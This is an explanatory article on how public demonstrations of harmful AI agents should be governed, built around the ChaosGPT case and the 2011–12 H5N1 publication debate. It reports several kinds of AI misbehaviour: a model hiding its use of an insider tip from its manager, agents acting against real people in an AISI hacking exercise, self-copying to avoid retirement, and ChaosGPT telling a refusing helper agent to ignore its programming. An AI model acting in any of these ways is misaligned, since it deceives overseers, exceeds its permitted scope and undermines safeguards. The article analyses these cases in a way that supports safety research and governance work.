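# Governing public demonstrations of AI agents pursuing harmful goals

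## What a public demonstration of a harmful agent is

A public demonstration of a harmful AI agent deliberately shows the public, or a chosen audience, the damage an AI system can or will do. Researchers, companies, campaigners and hobbyists have staged them. Examples range from ChaosGPT, an agent whose maker told it in 2023 to destroy humanity, to laboratory reports of models that attempt blackmail. A demonstration can warn people of a real danger in time to act, but it can also teach a method to someone who wants to use it, or leave the public believing in a danger that the test never showed. Disputes over governing these demonstrations concern who should run them, how much they should publish, and to whom.

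### How an agent works

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, which on its own produces only text. Software around the model, called a harness or scaffold, turns that text into action. *Sapien* (2026), a paper on restricting what agents may do, describes the cycle. The harness gives the model the user's task and a record of every step so far. The model either calls a tool, such as a function that reads an email or orders a bank transfer, or decides that the task is complete. If the model calls a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the record and returns the whole record to the model, which uses it to plan the next step. An agent asked to make "the bank transfer that I emailed Alice about" might search the mailbox, read the message and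 order the payment using the details in it.

This closed loop of planning, acting and observing distinguishes an agent from a single model call or a fixed script, according to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026). The loop also makes what a model says weak evidence of what an agent will do. In *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) point out that a questionnaire gives the model a short, tidy dilemma and a few fixed answers, while an agent at work has to infer the important facts from a stream of emails, files and chat messages, and has many more actions open to it. They concede that the evidence for a gap between questionnaire answers and agent behaviour is still preliminary. Even so, an agent that starts copying itself to avoid retirement demonstrates more than a chatbot that writes that it would.

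### Four kinds of demonstration

Demonstrations differ in where the harmful behaviour comes from:

- An operator tells the agent to do harm, as ChaosGPT's maker did.
- Researchers stage a scenario in which the agent has an ordinary goal and a harmful way of reaching it, and they record whether it chooses the harm.
- Researchers train a model to have bad aims so that they can study it. The result is a deliberately misaligned model, also called a model organism.
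- An agent misbehaves in a way that nobody planned, during a test of something else. The misconduct becomes a demonstration when the testers publish it.

Interpreting any of these demonstrations correctly requires distinguishing capability from propensity. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young roughly define a model as capable of a task if it would usually succeed when it tried. Its propensities are how it tends to behave without being instructed. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how a system could have one without the other. An AI system might try to prevent its own shutdown without knowing which commands would work, or it might do so competently when instructed but never otherwise.

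An agent that obeys a destructive order shows only capability, because the operator supplied the aim, and even that capability may be limited. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides the assessment of misuse into plausibility (whether the system can do this at all), performance (how well it does it) and observed use (whether people actually use it this way). One successful run establishes only plausibility. Assessing performance requires repeated measurement of quality, cost and advantage over existing methods. A failed run is weaker evidence than it seems, since a better prompt or an extra tool may bring out an ability that the testers missed.

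Researchers offer staged scenarios as evidence of propensity, because nobody asked the agent for the harm. In one that Summerfield and colleagues describe, a model managing a share portfolio received an insider tip and a worried email from its manager, and sometimes hid its use of the tip when the manager asked for a report. Summerfield and colleagues object to the standard of proof in such work. They compare it with the attempts of the 1970s to teach apes language, in which researchers relied on striking anecdotes, ran few controls and unknowingly prompted the animals. Some staged scenarios also prompt heavily. In one, the researchers told the model that nothing else mattered and that it should reach its goal "at all costs". That comes close to ordering the harm, and the closer a scenario comes to doing so, the less its result reveals about propensity.

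Pressure does have a legitimate use as a stress test. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures how often models use dangerous tools when they have them. It found rates of 2.2% for OpenAI's o3 and 7.8% for o4-mini under standard conditions, and rates of up to 59.3% under greater operational pressure. Because these rates depend on the test conditions, a report that omits the conditions leaves out most of the finding. A model's ability can also distort its measured rate. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues note in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) that common tests confuse propensity with capability when the situations vary in difficulty, so a model that tries to deceive but does it badly may appear honest. In their experiments, measuring both propensity and capability predicted behaviour better than measuring either alone.

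Researchers can use a deliberately misaligned model to study what a harmful goal leads to, or whether a safety test would catch it. Because they put the goal there themselves, the model is not evidence of how often ordinary training produces such goals.

Unplanned misconduct has become common enough to study across many runs. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with internet access and the developers' misuse filters turned off. AISI's *Incident Report* counts ten runs in which agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone or planted a temptation for them, so the results are better evidence of propensity than most staged scenarios. The rate still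 does not carry over to ordinary use, because faulty prompts in some runs implied that the task had no permitted solution, and AISI could not establish to what extent the agents believed the exercise was fictional.

The surroundings matter as much as the agent. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, audited 22 published incidents and proposed a simple product:

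*e = a × b*

Here *e* is the chance that an agent causes an effect outside its permitted scope at a given attempt, *a* is the chance that it tries, and *b* is the chance that the environment lets it succeed if it tries. An agent that tries to overstep in 10% of attempts causes such an effect in 1% of them if a barrier stops nine tries in ten, and in all 10% if there is no barrier. In 20 of the 22 incidents, the environment let something through. Bouke cautions that the two factors are not fully independent, because the openings an agent meets affect what it tries. A broader review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), rated the evidence for loss-of-control scenarios as weak because testing is immature, not because the risk was found to be low.

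### Information hazards, dual-use research and uplift

Accurate demonstrations carry what Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, calls an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen, can be hazardous, and so can a general idea without any details. Drawing attention to published information can also be hazardous, because it shortens the search for someone looking for ways to do harm. Proof that a thing is possible may by itself encourage imitators, so a demonstrator who withholds the code removes only part of the hazard. Secrecy also carries a risk, since a clumsy attempt to suppress an idea draws attention to its value.

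Bostrom's definition of an information hazard excludes false information. A demonstration that misleads the public does a separate kind of harm. Correcting the false impression requires publishing more detail about the test, which conflicts with containing an information hazard by publishing less.

Scientists in other fields call this problem dual-use research, meaning research done for good ends whose results could also be used to cause harm. One example is research on bird flu. According to the Partnership on AI, an organisation that develops shared practices for AI, the journal *Nature* considered redacting a paper on this research in 2012. In AI, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats some research on testing for dangerous capabilities as being of mutual interest, but warns that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive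 to share.

Uplift is the help a person gets from a tool or publication beyond what was already available. AI safety researchers mostly apply the word to tools. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), for example, defines it as an increase in human capability that results from access to AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that researchers measure uplift by comparing people who have the AI with people who have only a baseline such as the internet. The same comparison works for a published demonstration. An alarming transcript that repeats what any search engine returns gives almost no uplift.

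### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2, citing the risk of mass-produced fake news. Critics answered with arguments from computer security, where researchers usually publish software flaws after warning the maker. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines whether those arguments hold for AI.

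Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publishing a method gives attackers little help if they would have discovered it themselves or learned it from one another, or if they lack the skill, money or equipment to use it. Publication most helps people in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply the knowledge but could not discover it. Ready-made code widens this zone to include people with little skill, while a deep scientific insight helps experts most. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the popular excuse that another group will soon publish the same result. They say researchers should instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to adopt.

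Disclosing a weakness helps defenders most when they didn't already know about it, a fix exists, and the fix is easy to distribute. Software flaws meet these conditions well, since a patch often takes weeks, removes the flaw entirely and installs itself over the internet. A researcher published a flaw in master-key locks in 2003, but the only complete fix was to replace the locking system in each building. Much AI misuse is similarly hard to fix. For example, criminals have faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and no patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than disclosure does in computer security. They consider only security, so the other benefits of open science could still justify publishing.

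Agents fall on both sides of this line. A company that runs a model on its own computers can change the safeguards for every user at once, as a website owner can. Nobody can do that for an open-weight model, because anyone can download it and run it privately.

### An example with numbers

Suppose a researcher finds a weakness in a popular office agent that lets outsiders steal money. Of 200 would-be thieves, 40 already know the method. Another 50 could follow a published account but would never find it alone, and the remaining 110 could not use it even with the paper. Each thief who has the method has a one-in-ten chance each month of stealing $100,000, so the expected harm per thief is $10,000 a month. If the researcher stays silent, the maker finds and fixes the weakness after 12 months. If the researcher publishes, the fix comes in month two.

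| What happens | Thieves with the method | Months exposed | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence, late fix | 40 | 12 | $4.8 million |
| Publication, early fix | 90 | 2 | $1.8 million |
| Private warning, early fix, then publication | 40 | 2 | $0.8 million |
| Silence, no fix possible | 40 | 12 | $4.8 million |
| Publication, no fix possible | 90 | 12 | $10.8 million |

Publishing adds $1 million of harm because 50 new thieves steal for two months. It also prevents $4 million of harm because the 40 existing thieves are stopped ten months sooner. The researcher should therefore publish.

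If no fix exists, the 50 new thieves add $6 million over the same year and publication prevents nothing, so silence is better. If a fix arrives *t* months after publication, the added harm equals the prevented harm when 50*t* = 40(12 − *t*). This gives a break-even point of *t* = 5⅓ months, and publication is a net loss if the fix takes longer.

The private warning is better than both, but only if the maker acts on it quickly. If the maker takes six months to act without public pressure, 40 thieves keep working during that time, at a cost of $2.4 million, which is worse than immediate publication.

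### The choices open to a demonstrator

Publishing everything and staying silent are the two ends of a range, and a demonstrator can combine several of the options between them:

- Publish everything, including code and complete records of the runs. Other researchers can then check and repeat the work, and so can attackers.
- Redact the parts an imitator would need. Insights, detailed results, code, data and trained models can each be released or withheld separately. The danger is a misjudged cut: the Partnership on AI imagines a student who reconstructs a whole system from the parts its makers thought harmless.
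- Delay publication until a fix is ready, until a set date, or until an outside event such as a rival group's approaching release. Coordinated disclosure, which means telling those who can fix a weakness before telling the public, belongs here.
- Grant tiered access, publishing the findings openly and giving sensitive details only to vetted applicants. Vetting takes resources and invites accusations of gatekeeping.
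- Brief a company, a government or a group of experts privately and publish nothing. This works poorly where nobody owns the weakness. With realistic fake video, the Partnership on AI observes, the vulnerability is a feature of human vision, and it is unclear whom to notify.
- Do not run the test. Research creates the information that an adversary may later obtain, and a test can do damage directly. After its July incident AISI decided that its evaluators must justify internet access instead of granting it by default. The price of not testing is that the first person to find the danger may be someone who means to use it.

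The demonstrator usually has a stake in the choice of whether to release. Release helps academic careers and brings commercial publicity, while a company may profit from keeping an advance to itself. The Partnership on AI warns that a firm can present the protection of its intellectual property as social responsibility.

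## ChaosGPT, the agent told to destroy humanity

In April 2023, an anonymous user instructed an AI agent called ChaosGPT to destroy humanity and published the attempt on YouTube and Twitter. The agent searched the web for weapons, failed to recruit another AI, and posted threats, but it harmed nobody. The case shows that a private person could stage such a demonstration with only a free program and an OpenAI account.

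### The program and its instructions

On 30 March 2023 Toran Bruce Richards, the Edinburgh-based founder of the small software company Significant Gravitas, released a free program named Auto-GPT. It was one of the first widely available harnesses, connecting OpenAI's language models to the internet and giving them files to use as memory. *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (Kahn, 2023) describes people using Auto-GPT and its imitators to research products, prepare podcasts and test software.

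ChaosGPT was a modified copy of Auto-GPT. According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, the user assigned the model the character of a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI". The user also set it five goals:

- wipe out the human race
- rule the world
- spread chaos
- manipulate people into doing its will
- live forever

Finally, the user switched on "continuous mode", in which the program carries out each step without waiting for a person to approve it. Inquirer Technology's *ChaosGPT 'Wants To Destroy Humanity'* quotes the warning in the video that the mode was "potentially dangerous" and that the program might run forever or do things the user would not normally authorise.

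### What the agent did

The first video appeared on 5 April, six days after the release of Auto-GPT. It runs for about 25 minutes. Know Your Meme, a website that documents internet trends, counted more than 119,000 views in the first week.

At each step the program displayed the model's output under headings such as "thoughts", "reasoning", "plan" and "criticism". The first plan, which Futurism reproduced, was to search Google for the most destructive weapons, write an article about the results, and include the weapons in later plans. The search found a news article about the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear device that the Soviet Union tested in 1961. The agent then planned to tweet about the bomb to attract followers.

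Auto-GPT could also start other agents and give them tasks. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'* recounts how ChaosGPT started an agent that ran on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, and asked it to research deadly weapons. The second agent replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT then tried to deceive it and told it to ignore its programming. The second agent still refused, and ChaosGPT went back to searching Google.

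When Vice covered the video, the agent's only effect on the world was two tweets from an account with 19 followers. One was a question about what would happen if it got hold of a Tsar Bomba. The other described human beings as destructive and selfish and included the words "we must eliminate them". It is unclear whether the agent posted the tweets itself. Its listed tools were web browsing, reading and writing files, communicating with other GPT agents, and running code. It could have posted by running code, but the user could equally have copied the text to Twitter.

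On 9 April the account began trying to recruit internet personalities. Harrison Dupré's *AI Tasked With Destroying Humanity Now Trying New Tactic* describes a second video that followed, in which the model's output ranked the goals by how achievable they were. The agent put off destroying humanity because it lacked power and resources, and chose manipulation, which it could attempt with what it had. It now planned to read and answer replies to its tweets and to study persuasion, while keeping its methods legal. By then publicity had brought the account about 10,000 followers, and the comments contained far more derision than praise.

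A poster in *ChaosGPT*, a discussion on OpenAI's community forum, said that Twitter later banned the account, but gave no date or reason. Another poster doubted that the agent was still running, since it was only a copy of Auto-GPT and would stop when its owner switched off the laptop. In October 2023, Richards's company raised $12 million to develop Auto-GPT.

### GPT-3.5 or GPT-4

Reports differ on which model ChaosGPT used. The Decoder named GPT-3.5. Fox News linked the agent to GPT-4, which OpenAI had released weeks earlier, and a poster on OpenAI's forum thought it ran on "mostly GPT-4". The video's description mentioned only a modified Auto-GPT and OpenAI's official API, the paid service through which outside programs use its models.

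Both versions may be partly right. An April 2023 copy of Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT* page describes a program driven by GPT-4 that used GPT-3.5 to summarise files, and the helper that refused to research weapons also ran on GPT-3.5. GPT-4 is therefore more likely to have been the main model, but Auto-GPT could also run entirely on GPT-3.5, so the disagreement remains unresolved. Which model ran the agent affects how much its failure meant even at the time, because a GPT-3.5 agent would not have tested the best model then on sale.

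### The headlines and the record

IFLScience reported that an AI program was currently "attempting to establish global dominance and destroy humanity". In its headline, The Decoder called ChaosGPT the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI. Fox News found the bot's "commitment to the objective" unsettling and wrongly credited Auto-GPT to OpenAI. These descriptions accurately convey what ChaosGPT was told to do, but they are misleading about how dangerous it was. Many of the articles under such headlines were more sober, and several treated the episode as comedy.

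Some academic accounts also overstate what happened. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) states that the project "bypassed the AI's safety filters", and *Towards Safer Generative Language Models* (2023), a survey, states that ChaosGPT "circumvented AI's safety barriers". Press accounts of the video do not describe any bypass. The user had ordinary access through the official API, the main model accepted the goals, and ChaosGPT tried but failed to overcome the only refusal on record. OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy*, an undated page from the period of its GPT-3 models, told API users that they were dealing with "the raw model" and that the company did not filter out negative responses. OpenAI offered developers a free, optional screening tool.

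Any model that accepts an order to destroy humanity has arguably failed as a safeguard, whatever the user did to get there. But that failure is different from a bypass, which would suggest that the user had some skill. On the available evidence, the user only had to type in the goals.

### What the stunt showed

The argument for dismissing ChaosGPT is that it was weak. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* calls it "merely a warning", because it could not make successful long-term plans, hack computers, or survive and spread. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls such demonstrations "impotent". ChaosGPT is also no evidence of what AI agents tend to do on their own, since the user supplied both the aim and the personality. One forum poster said the agent was making all the classic villain's mistakes, perhaps because the model had learned from so many stories about film and cartoon villains.

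The demonstration did at least show that a commercial model accepted an order to kill everyone and worked on it step by step, while another model from the same company refused to help. The agent's failure is weaker evidence, because it comes from a single run with a few tools, and the maker chose to publish that run.

The ChaosGPT episode is even weaker evidence about the agents of late 2026. ChaosGPT could run code and was told to cause destruction, but it got no further than using Google and Twitter. In AISI's hacking exercise of July 2026, some agents took action against real people and organisations.

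The other reading is that the danger comes from the user. Futurism was worried mostly by the human motives behind the experiment, not by anything the AI achieved. *Superintelligence Strategy* makes the more general argument that a loss of control requires only one person to release a capable agent without safeguards. If ten million people had such an agent and one in a million gave it a destructive goal, that would be ten people.

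ChaosGPT is reasonable evidence that somebody will quickly give an AI agent a destructive order, and that providers should plan for this, but it doesn't reliably show how often this will happen. The motive is also uncertain. Most posters on OpenAI's forum took it for a joke, and someone who enjoys telling a weak program to destroy humanity might not give the same order to one that could carry it out. That would reduce the number of people who try. It would not help when someone does give the order, because an agent in continuous mode receives the same instruction whether the person is joking or serious.

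An earlier hobbyist project produced more knowledge than ChaosGPT did. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a chatbot on posts from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse, and drew sharp questions about ethics. But Kilcher worked under his own name, and others could examine the model. Mellor (2022) reports that it beat well-known models on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. Kilcher acknowledged that this might only expose a flaw in the test, and Clément Delangue, the head of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, credited the work with "interesting insights" into the limits of such benchmarks. ChaosGPT's maker published a performance, without the comparisons or repeated runs that would have let others learn more from it.

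### Whether it gave anyone uplift

The video gave a would-be attacker almost no useful information. The agent made its main discovery about weapons in a news article near the top of a Google search, and it never obtained a weapon or a usable plan for getting one.

Auto-GPT was a more plausible source of uplift than ChaosGPT. Kahn warned that programs like it could write and run code for cyberattacks or fraud and spread misinformation automatically. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told him that such agents were potentially much more powerful than language models alone and could be difficult to control, although he considered surprise bills from OpenAI the most immediate risk. Anyone could already download Auto-GPT before ChaosGPT appeared, but the stunt could publicize the idea of giving an agent a destructive goal, reaching people who had not thought of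 it.

ChaosGPT also misled some viewers. One poster on OpenAI's forum wanted it shut down immediately, in case it hacked into a country's nuclear weapons, and suspected that its clumsiness was a trick to make people think it was harmless. The same poster said the case had persuaded them to support a six-month pause in AI development, a proposal then under public debate. Another poster replied that OpenAI had tested GPT-4's hacking ability and found the model less efficient than a human professional.

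### Who could have stopped it

OpenAI had the most direct control. Auto-GPT needs an API key, a code tied to a customer's account, so the company could have stopped the agent by revoking one key. It also had grounds to act. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023), in force since February, prohibited violent content and activity with a high risk of physical harm, and allowed the company to suspend or close accounts for serious or repeated violations. The sharing policy, which covered public demonstrations, required users to review each output by hand, put their own or their company's name on it, and clearly label it as AI-generated. The account's name arguably met the labelling rule. The user broke the rule on names by staying anonymous, and if the program was posting by itself, nobody was reviewing its output.

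But OpenAI no longer checked projects in advance. Its 2021 guidelines had ruled out tweet generators, and developers had to register their applications until November 2022, when the company replaced registration with automated and manual monitoring. Vice, The Decoder and Futurism mention no action by OpenAI against the user, and the second video suggests that the user still had access after the first made the news. The only safeguard that visibly worked was the helper's refusal, which presumably came from OpenAI's training of the model.

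The present rules are stricter. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective from 20 November, prohibit violence, weapons development and the circumvention of safeguards. They also prohibit "unsolicited safety testing", although OpenAI may grant exceptions to specific partners. A hobbyist who repeated the stunt today could break the rules even if it was meant as a sincere warning. OpenAI would then have a clear basis for closing the account, but the rules also let the company decide who may publicly demonstrate the faults of its products.

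Other providers have adopted their own rules. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) records that seven companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, shared their policies on preventing and monitoring misuse around the UK's AI safety summit of November 2023. Providers can enforce such rules only when they run the model themselves, because someone who runs a model privately has no account to close. The investor Nathan Benaich told Kahn in 2023 that free models as capable as GPT-4 might one day power these agents, and they now can.

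Richards had less control than OpenAI because Auto-GPT's licence allowed anyone to modify the program, and withdrawing the program would not have erased existing copies. The project relied on the warning about continuous mode and on a disclaimer that made users solely responsible for whatever the software did.

Twitter banned the account, which took away the agent's audience but did not affect the program. Twitter's *Violent Speech Policy* (2023) prohibited threats of violence and any expressed desire for it, which easily covers a call to eliminate humanity. Fortune (2023) noted that the company already had a zero-tolerance rule against violent threats in 2021. One forum poster argued that the account was plainly a joke, which would favor leniency. A later version of the policy allows some satire and artistic expression that conveys a viewpoint without instigating real violence. YouTube hosted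 both videos, and the press reports describe no action by the company.

They also do not mention any police or court involvement. The agent had damaged nothing, so there was no victim to bring a claim. Courts may have more to decide when agents do cause damage. Tangermann (2026), in *It's Starting to Look Like Frontier AI Labs Will Be Taken Down*, asks whether OpenAI and Anthropic are liable for hacking by agents they cannot fully control. If ChaosGPT had harmed someone, its user would have been a more obvious defendant than OpenAI because the user gave the order, but a claimant would first have had to identify the user.

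## The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

Nobody reviewed the ChaosGPT videos before their maker posted them, but an expert board reviewed two bird flu papers in 2011 because the US government feared that they could help someone start a pandemic. The board first advised the journals to leave out the methods. Officials tried to arrange tiered access to those details but failed. The board then changed its mind, and both papers appeared in full in 2012.

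### What the two teams showed

H5N1 is a type of influenza that has killed birds in large numbers since 1997 and occasionally infects people, mostly those in close contact with poultry. About 60% of the people known to have caught it have died. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) notes that this figure is disputed because it leaves out infected people who never saw a doctor. The virus rarely passes between people, and before 2011 scientists did not know whether it could evolve to spread easily among mammals.

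Two teams funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, set out to answer that question. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo led the other. Both used ferrets, which flu researchers often study in place of people. Each team produced a modified virus that spread through the air between ferrets, and found that this required relatively few genetic changes. The experiments did not show how likely those changes were to occur in nature, or whether the modified viruses would spread among humans.

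Fouchier announced his result at a flu conference in Malta in September 2011. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* (Murdock and Koepsell, 2014) reports that he called the experiment "stupid" and its success "very bad news". He also described the virus as probably one of the most dangerous anyone could make. The press soon learned that he had submitted a full account to the journal *Science*. Kawaoka had submitted his to *Nature*.

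### The advice to redact

That autumn the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) whether the journals should publish. The government had created the board in 2004, after the anthrax letters of 2001, to advise on biological research that others might misuse. Its members included microbiologists, public health experts and lawyers, and they held security clearances. But Epstein (2025) points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the board had no legal power to stop a paper or order changes.

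Accounts differ on who prompted the review. Resnik (2024), in *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, writes that the two journals requested it. Ehrlich (2014), a retired judge who sat on the board, writes in *H5N1* that the White House's national security staff saw the manuscripts and took their concerns to the Department of Health and Human Services, which then turned to the board.

The board had faced a similar choice in 2005, when it recommended full publication of work that reconstructed the 1918 flu virus. Its chair, Paul Keim, later had some regrets about that and wished the members had been given more time, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. This time the members voted unanimously for redaction. On 20 December 2011 they advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but omit the methods and any other details that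 would let someone repeat the experiments. They also wanted the authors to explain the expected benefits and the safety precautions. The health department agreed and passed the advice on as a request.

*Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, 2013) reprints an article in which board members explained their reasons. They feared that the details would help a person, an organisation or a government make a similar virus. They considered the possible harm unusually large, because the world was not prepared for an H5N1 virus that spread between people and stayed as deadly as before. They also thought that society could get much of the benefit from the result alone, since governments could start preparing once they knew that the virus could adapt to mammals, even without knowing how. Butler and Ledford report in *Biosecurity Board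 Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that the board also expected full publication to draw more laboratories into the work, which would make an accidental release more likely.

The journals did not have to comply. In 2005 the same department had asked another journal to withhold a paper on poisoning the milk supply, and the journal published it anyway. *Science* and *Nature* were willing to print shortened papers, but only if scientists with a legitimate need could obtain the rest. *Science* asked the government for a written plan to get the missing details to every responsible scientist who requested them, and the government began work on one.

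### The researchers' moratorium

On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause on experiments that could make highly pathogenic H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, and on any experiment with live viruses that already spread between ferrets. NIH (2012) welcomed the decision and promised that US agencies conducting or funding such work would observe the pause too.

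Keim called this "an Asilomar moment", after the 1975 conference in California at which geneticists drew up safety rules for combining DNA from different organisms. The geneticists had suspended their experiments while they worked out the dangers, but the flu researchers had already finished the two experiments in dispute, so their pause could limit only later work. It lasted much longer than planned, because they extended it by several months while argument over safety rules continued. They ended it in January 2013, by which time they considered some countries ready for the work to resume.

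### Why restricted access failed

The World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012 to decide what to do with the papers. They included the researchers and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. Under tight security, the participants read each paper in full and in redacted form. They then tried to work out who would choose the recipients if access were restricted, what a laboratory would have to prove to get the details, how to send them safely, and whether they would stay secret.

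The group agreed that redaction was not viable for these two papers. No system existed for sharing the details, and national and international laws would make one slow to build. The group thought health agencies needed the data urgently. The people who could use the information also worked in many countries and institutions, and each new recipient would make a leak more likely.

Some participants raised the more basic objection that a knowledgeable scientist could probably work out whatever the journals removed, because both teams had used familiar methods. This argument is persuasive about experts, but redaction could still have slowed people in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", who could not have devised the method themselves.

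International politics made the plan even harder. Countries with H5N1 outbreaks supply the virus samples this research depends on. Some had objected that WHO passed their samples to vaccine companies while they got nothing in return. In May 2011, after years of negotiation, WHO's members had adopted an agreement under which countries would share both viruses and the benefits of studying them. A list of approved readers drawn up in Washington could easily have looked like a breach of that agreement.

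No one in Washington wanted to run the scheme, either. Ken Berns, a board member, told Holtcamp that there was no good international way to pass on the details and that "no agency was willing to take it on". When the board met again in March, officials said they were still looking for a mechanism. Maher concludes in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* that the officials had in effect ruled out redaction, leaving members to vote for full publication or none. NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) later described the available options as "binary", either open publication or severe restriction, such as classification. A working system of tiered access came only years later, with papers on AI-designed toxins.

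### The reversal of March 2012

The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper. It voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper once he had clarified several scientific points.

The members had learned a good deal since December. One of the scientists who had modified the virus explained that it had killed ferrets only when put directly into their airways, not when they caught it from one another through the air. This made the result look less alarming than Fouchier's remarks had suggested. The board also saw unpublished data on how H5N1 was evolving in the wild and received a classified security briefing. During the meeting, the government issued a new policy for reviewing dual-use research earlier.

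NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains both sides' reasoning. The majority held that scientists should communicate research freely unless others could directly misuse it to cause serious harm soon, or the possible harm was too great for any benefit to justify. They concluded that neither paper met that test, because the viruses did not appear to be both highly pathogenic and transmissible through the air. They now saw more value in the details for monitoring outbreaks and choosing vaccine strains, and feared that withholding them would damage international cooperation. They attached the condition that Fouchier not add information that would enable someone to make a virus with both properties.

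The six dissenters concluded from the same evidence that Fouchier's virus appeared to spread through the air and to be as harmful as the strain he had made it from, and that his paper gave readers enough information to misuse the work in the near term. They worried less about Kawaoka's paper because his team had used less virulent strains. They also doubted that the benefits would arrive soon, because viruses in nature might evolve along other paths and health agencies were poorly equipped to detect a dangerous strain before it spread.

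The board's members and critics disagree about which change mattered most. Kawaoka credited a better understanding of what the work meant for public health. Berns emphasised the failure of redaction. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University who opposed the research, also thought the decision was practical, because much of the information was already public and the rest would probably leak. The board could not simply repeat its December advice because there was no system for restricted access. But it could still have advised against publishing Fouchier's paper at all, and the new view of the danger seems the more likely reason that 12 members preferred full publication.

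In its November 2012 report, NSABB acknowledged that such assessments depend on "informed but subjective judgments". It proposed four signs that communication of H5N1 research might need to be restricted: the work makes the virus more dangerous in a way that threatens substantial harm; the harm could come soon; vaccines and other defences are inadequate; and misuse would take little extra information and only readily available skills or materials. A paper might warrant restriction without showing all four. The board also suggested that authors might delay reporting a finding until countermeasures were ready.

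### Osterholm's complaint

Michael Osterholm, an infectious disease specialist at the University of Minnesota, was one of the six dissenters. On 12 April he wrote to Amy Patterson, the NIH official responsible for science policy, that officials had designed the March meeting "to produce the outcome that occurred". Someone leaked the letter to *Nature*.

Osterholm objected that the invited flu experts did the same kind of research and therefore had an interest in the decision. No one from the front line of flu surveillance was there to test the claim that the papers would help. He found the security briefing too incomplete to be useful. MDedge's *Controversy Over H5N1 Flu Continues* reports that he did not accuse the government of a "sinister motive" but thought it had looked for a way out of a difficult situation instead of weighing the risks properly. He also thought the board had only postponed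 deciding when to redact.

NIH replied that it had planned the meeting to give the revised papers the most rigorous scientific review possible. KFF Health News' *NIH Responds To Criticism Over Handling Of Controversial Bird Flu Studies* (2012) describes a letter of 25 April in which Patterson denied that the agency had aimed for a particular result. She also argued that redaction could make the United States appear to be withholding vital health information from the regions most at risk, according to *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*, a report from the news service of CIDRAP, Osterholm's own centre. Osterholm wrote that he had recommended independent experts whom NIH did not invite, but Patterson said he had recommended no speakers.

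Six members heard the same speakers and still voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, which is some evidence that the meeting was not rigged. Osterholm's complaint about conflicts of interest is harder to dismiss, because NIH had paid for both studies and its staff organised the review. Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute that funded the work, took part in the board's debate as a non-voting member. Ehrlich argues that an agency has a stake in promoting research it chose to fund, though she does not allege bias in the agenda. She proposes an independent presidential commission with its own staff, budget and agenda, in which the funder's representatives would have a limited role.

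### The Dutch export licence

On 20 April Francis Collins, the director of NIH, announced that he and the health secretary accepted the board's advice. Kawaoka's paper could now go ahead, and *Nature* published it online on 2 May. Fouchier still needed permission from his own government.

The American debate had taken Dutch officials by surprise. According to UNODA (2021), the United Nations' disarmament office, they saw an export licence as the only tool they had. Dutch ministers said Fouchier needed one to send detailed information about the virus outside the European Union. Scientists called this censorship, and in mid-April Fouchier said he would submit the paper without a licence, but he then applied for one under protest. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) notes that he might otherwise have faced up to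 six years in prison and $102,000 in fines. The government granted the licence on 27 April, and *Science* published the paper in June.

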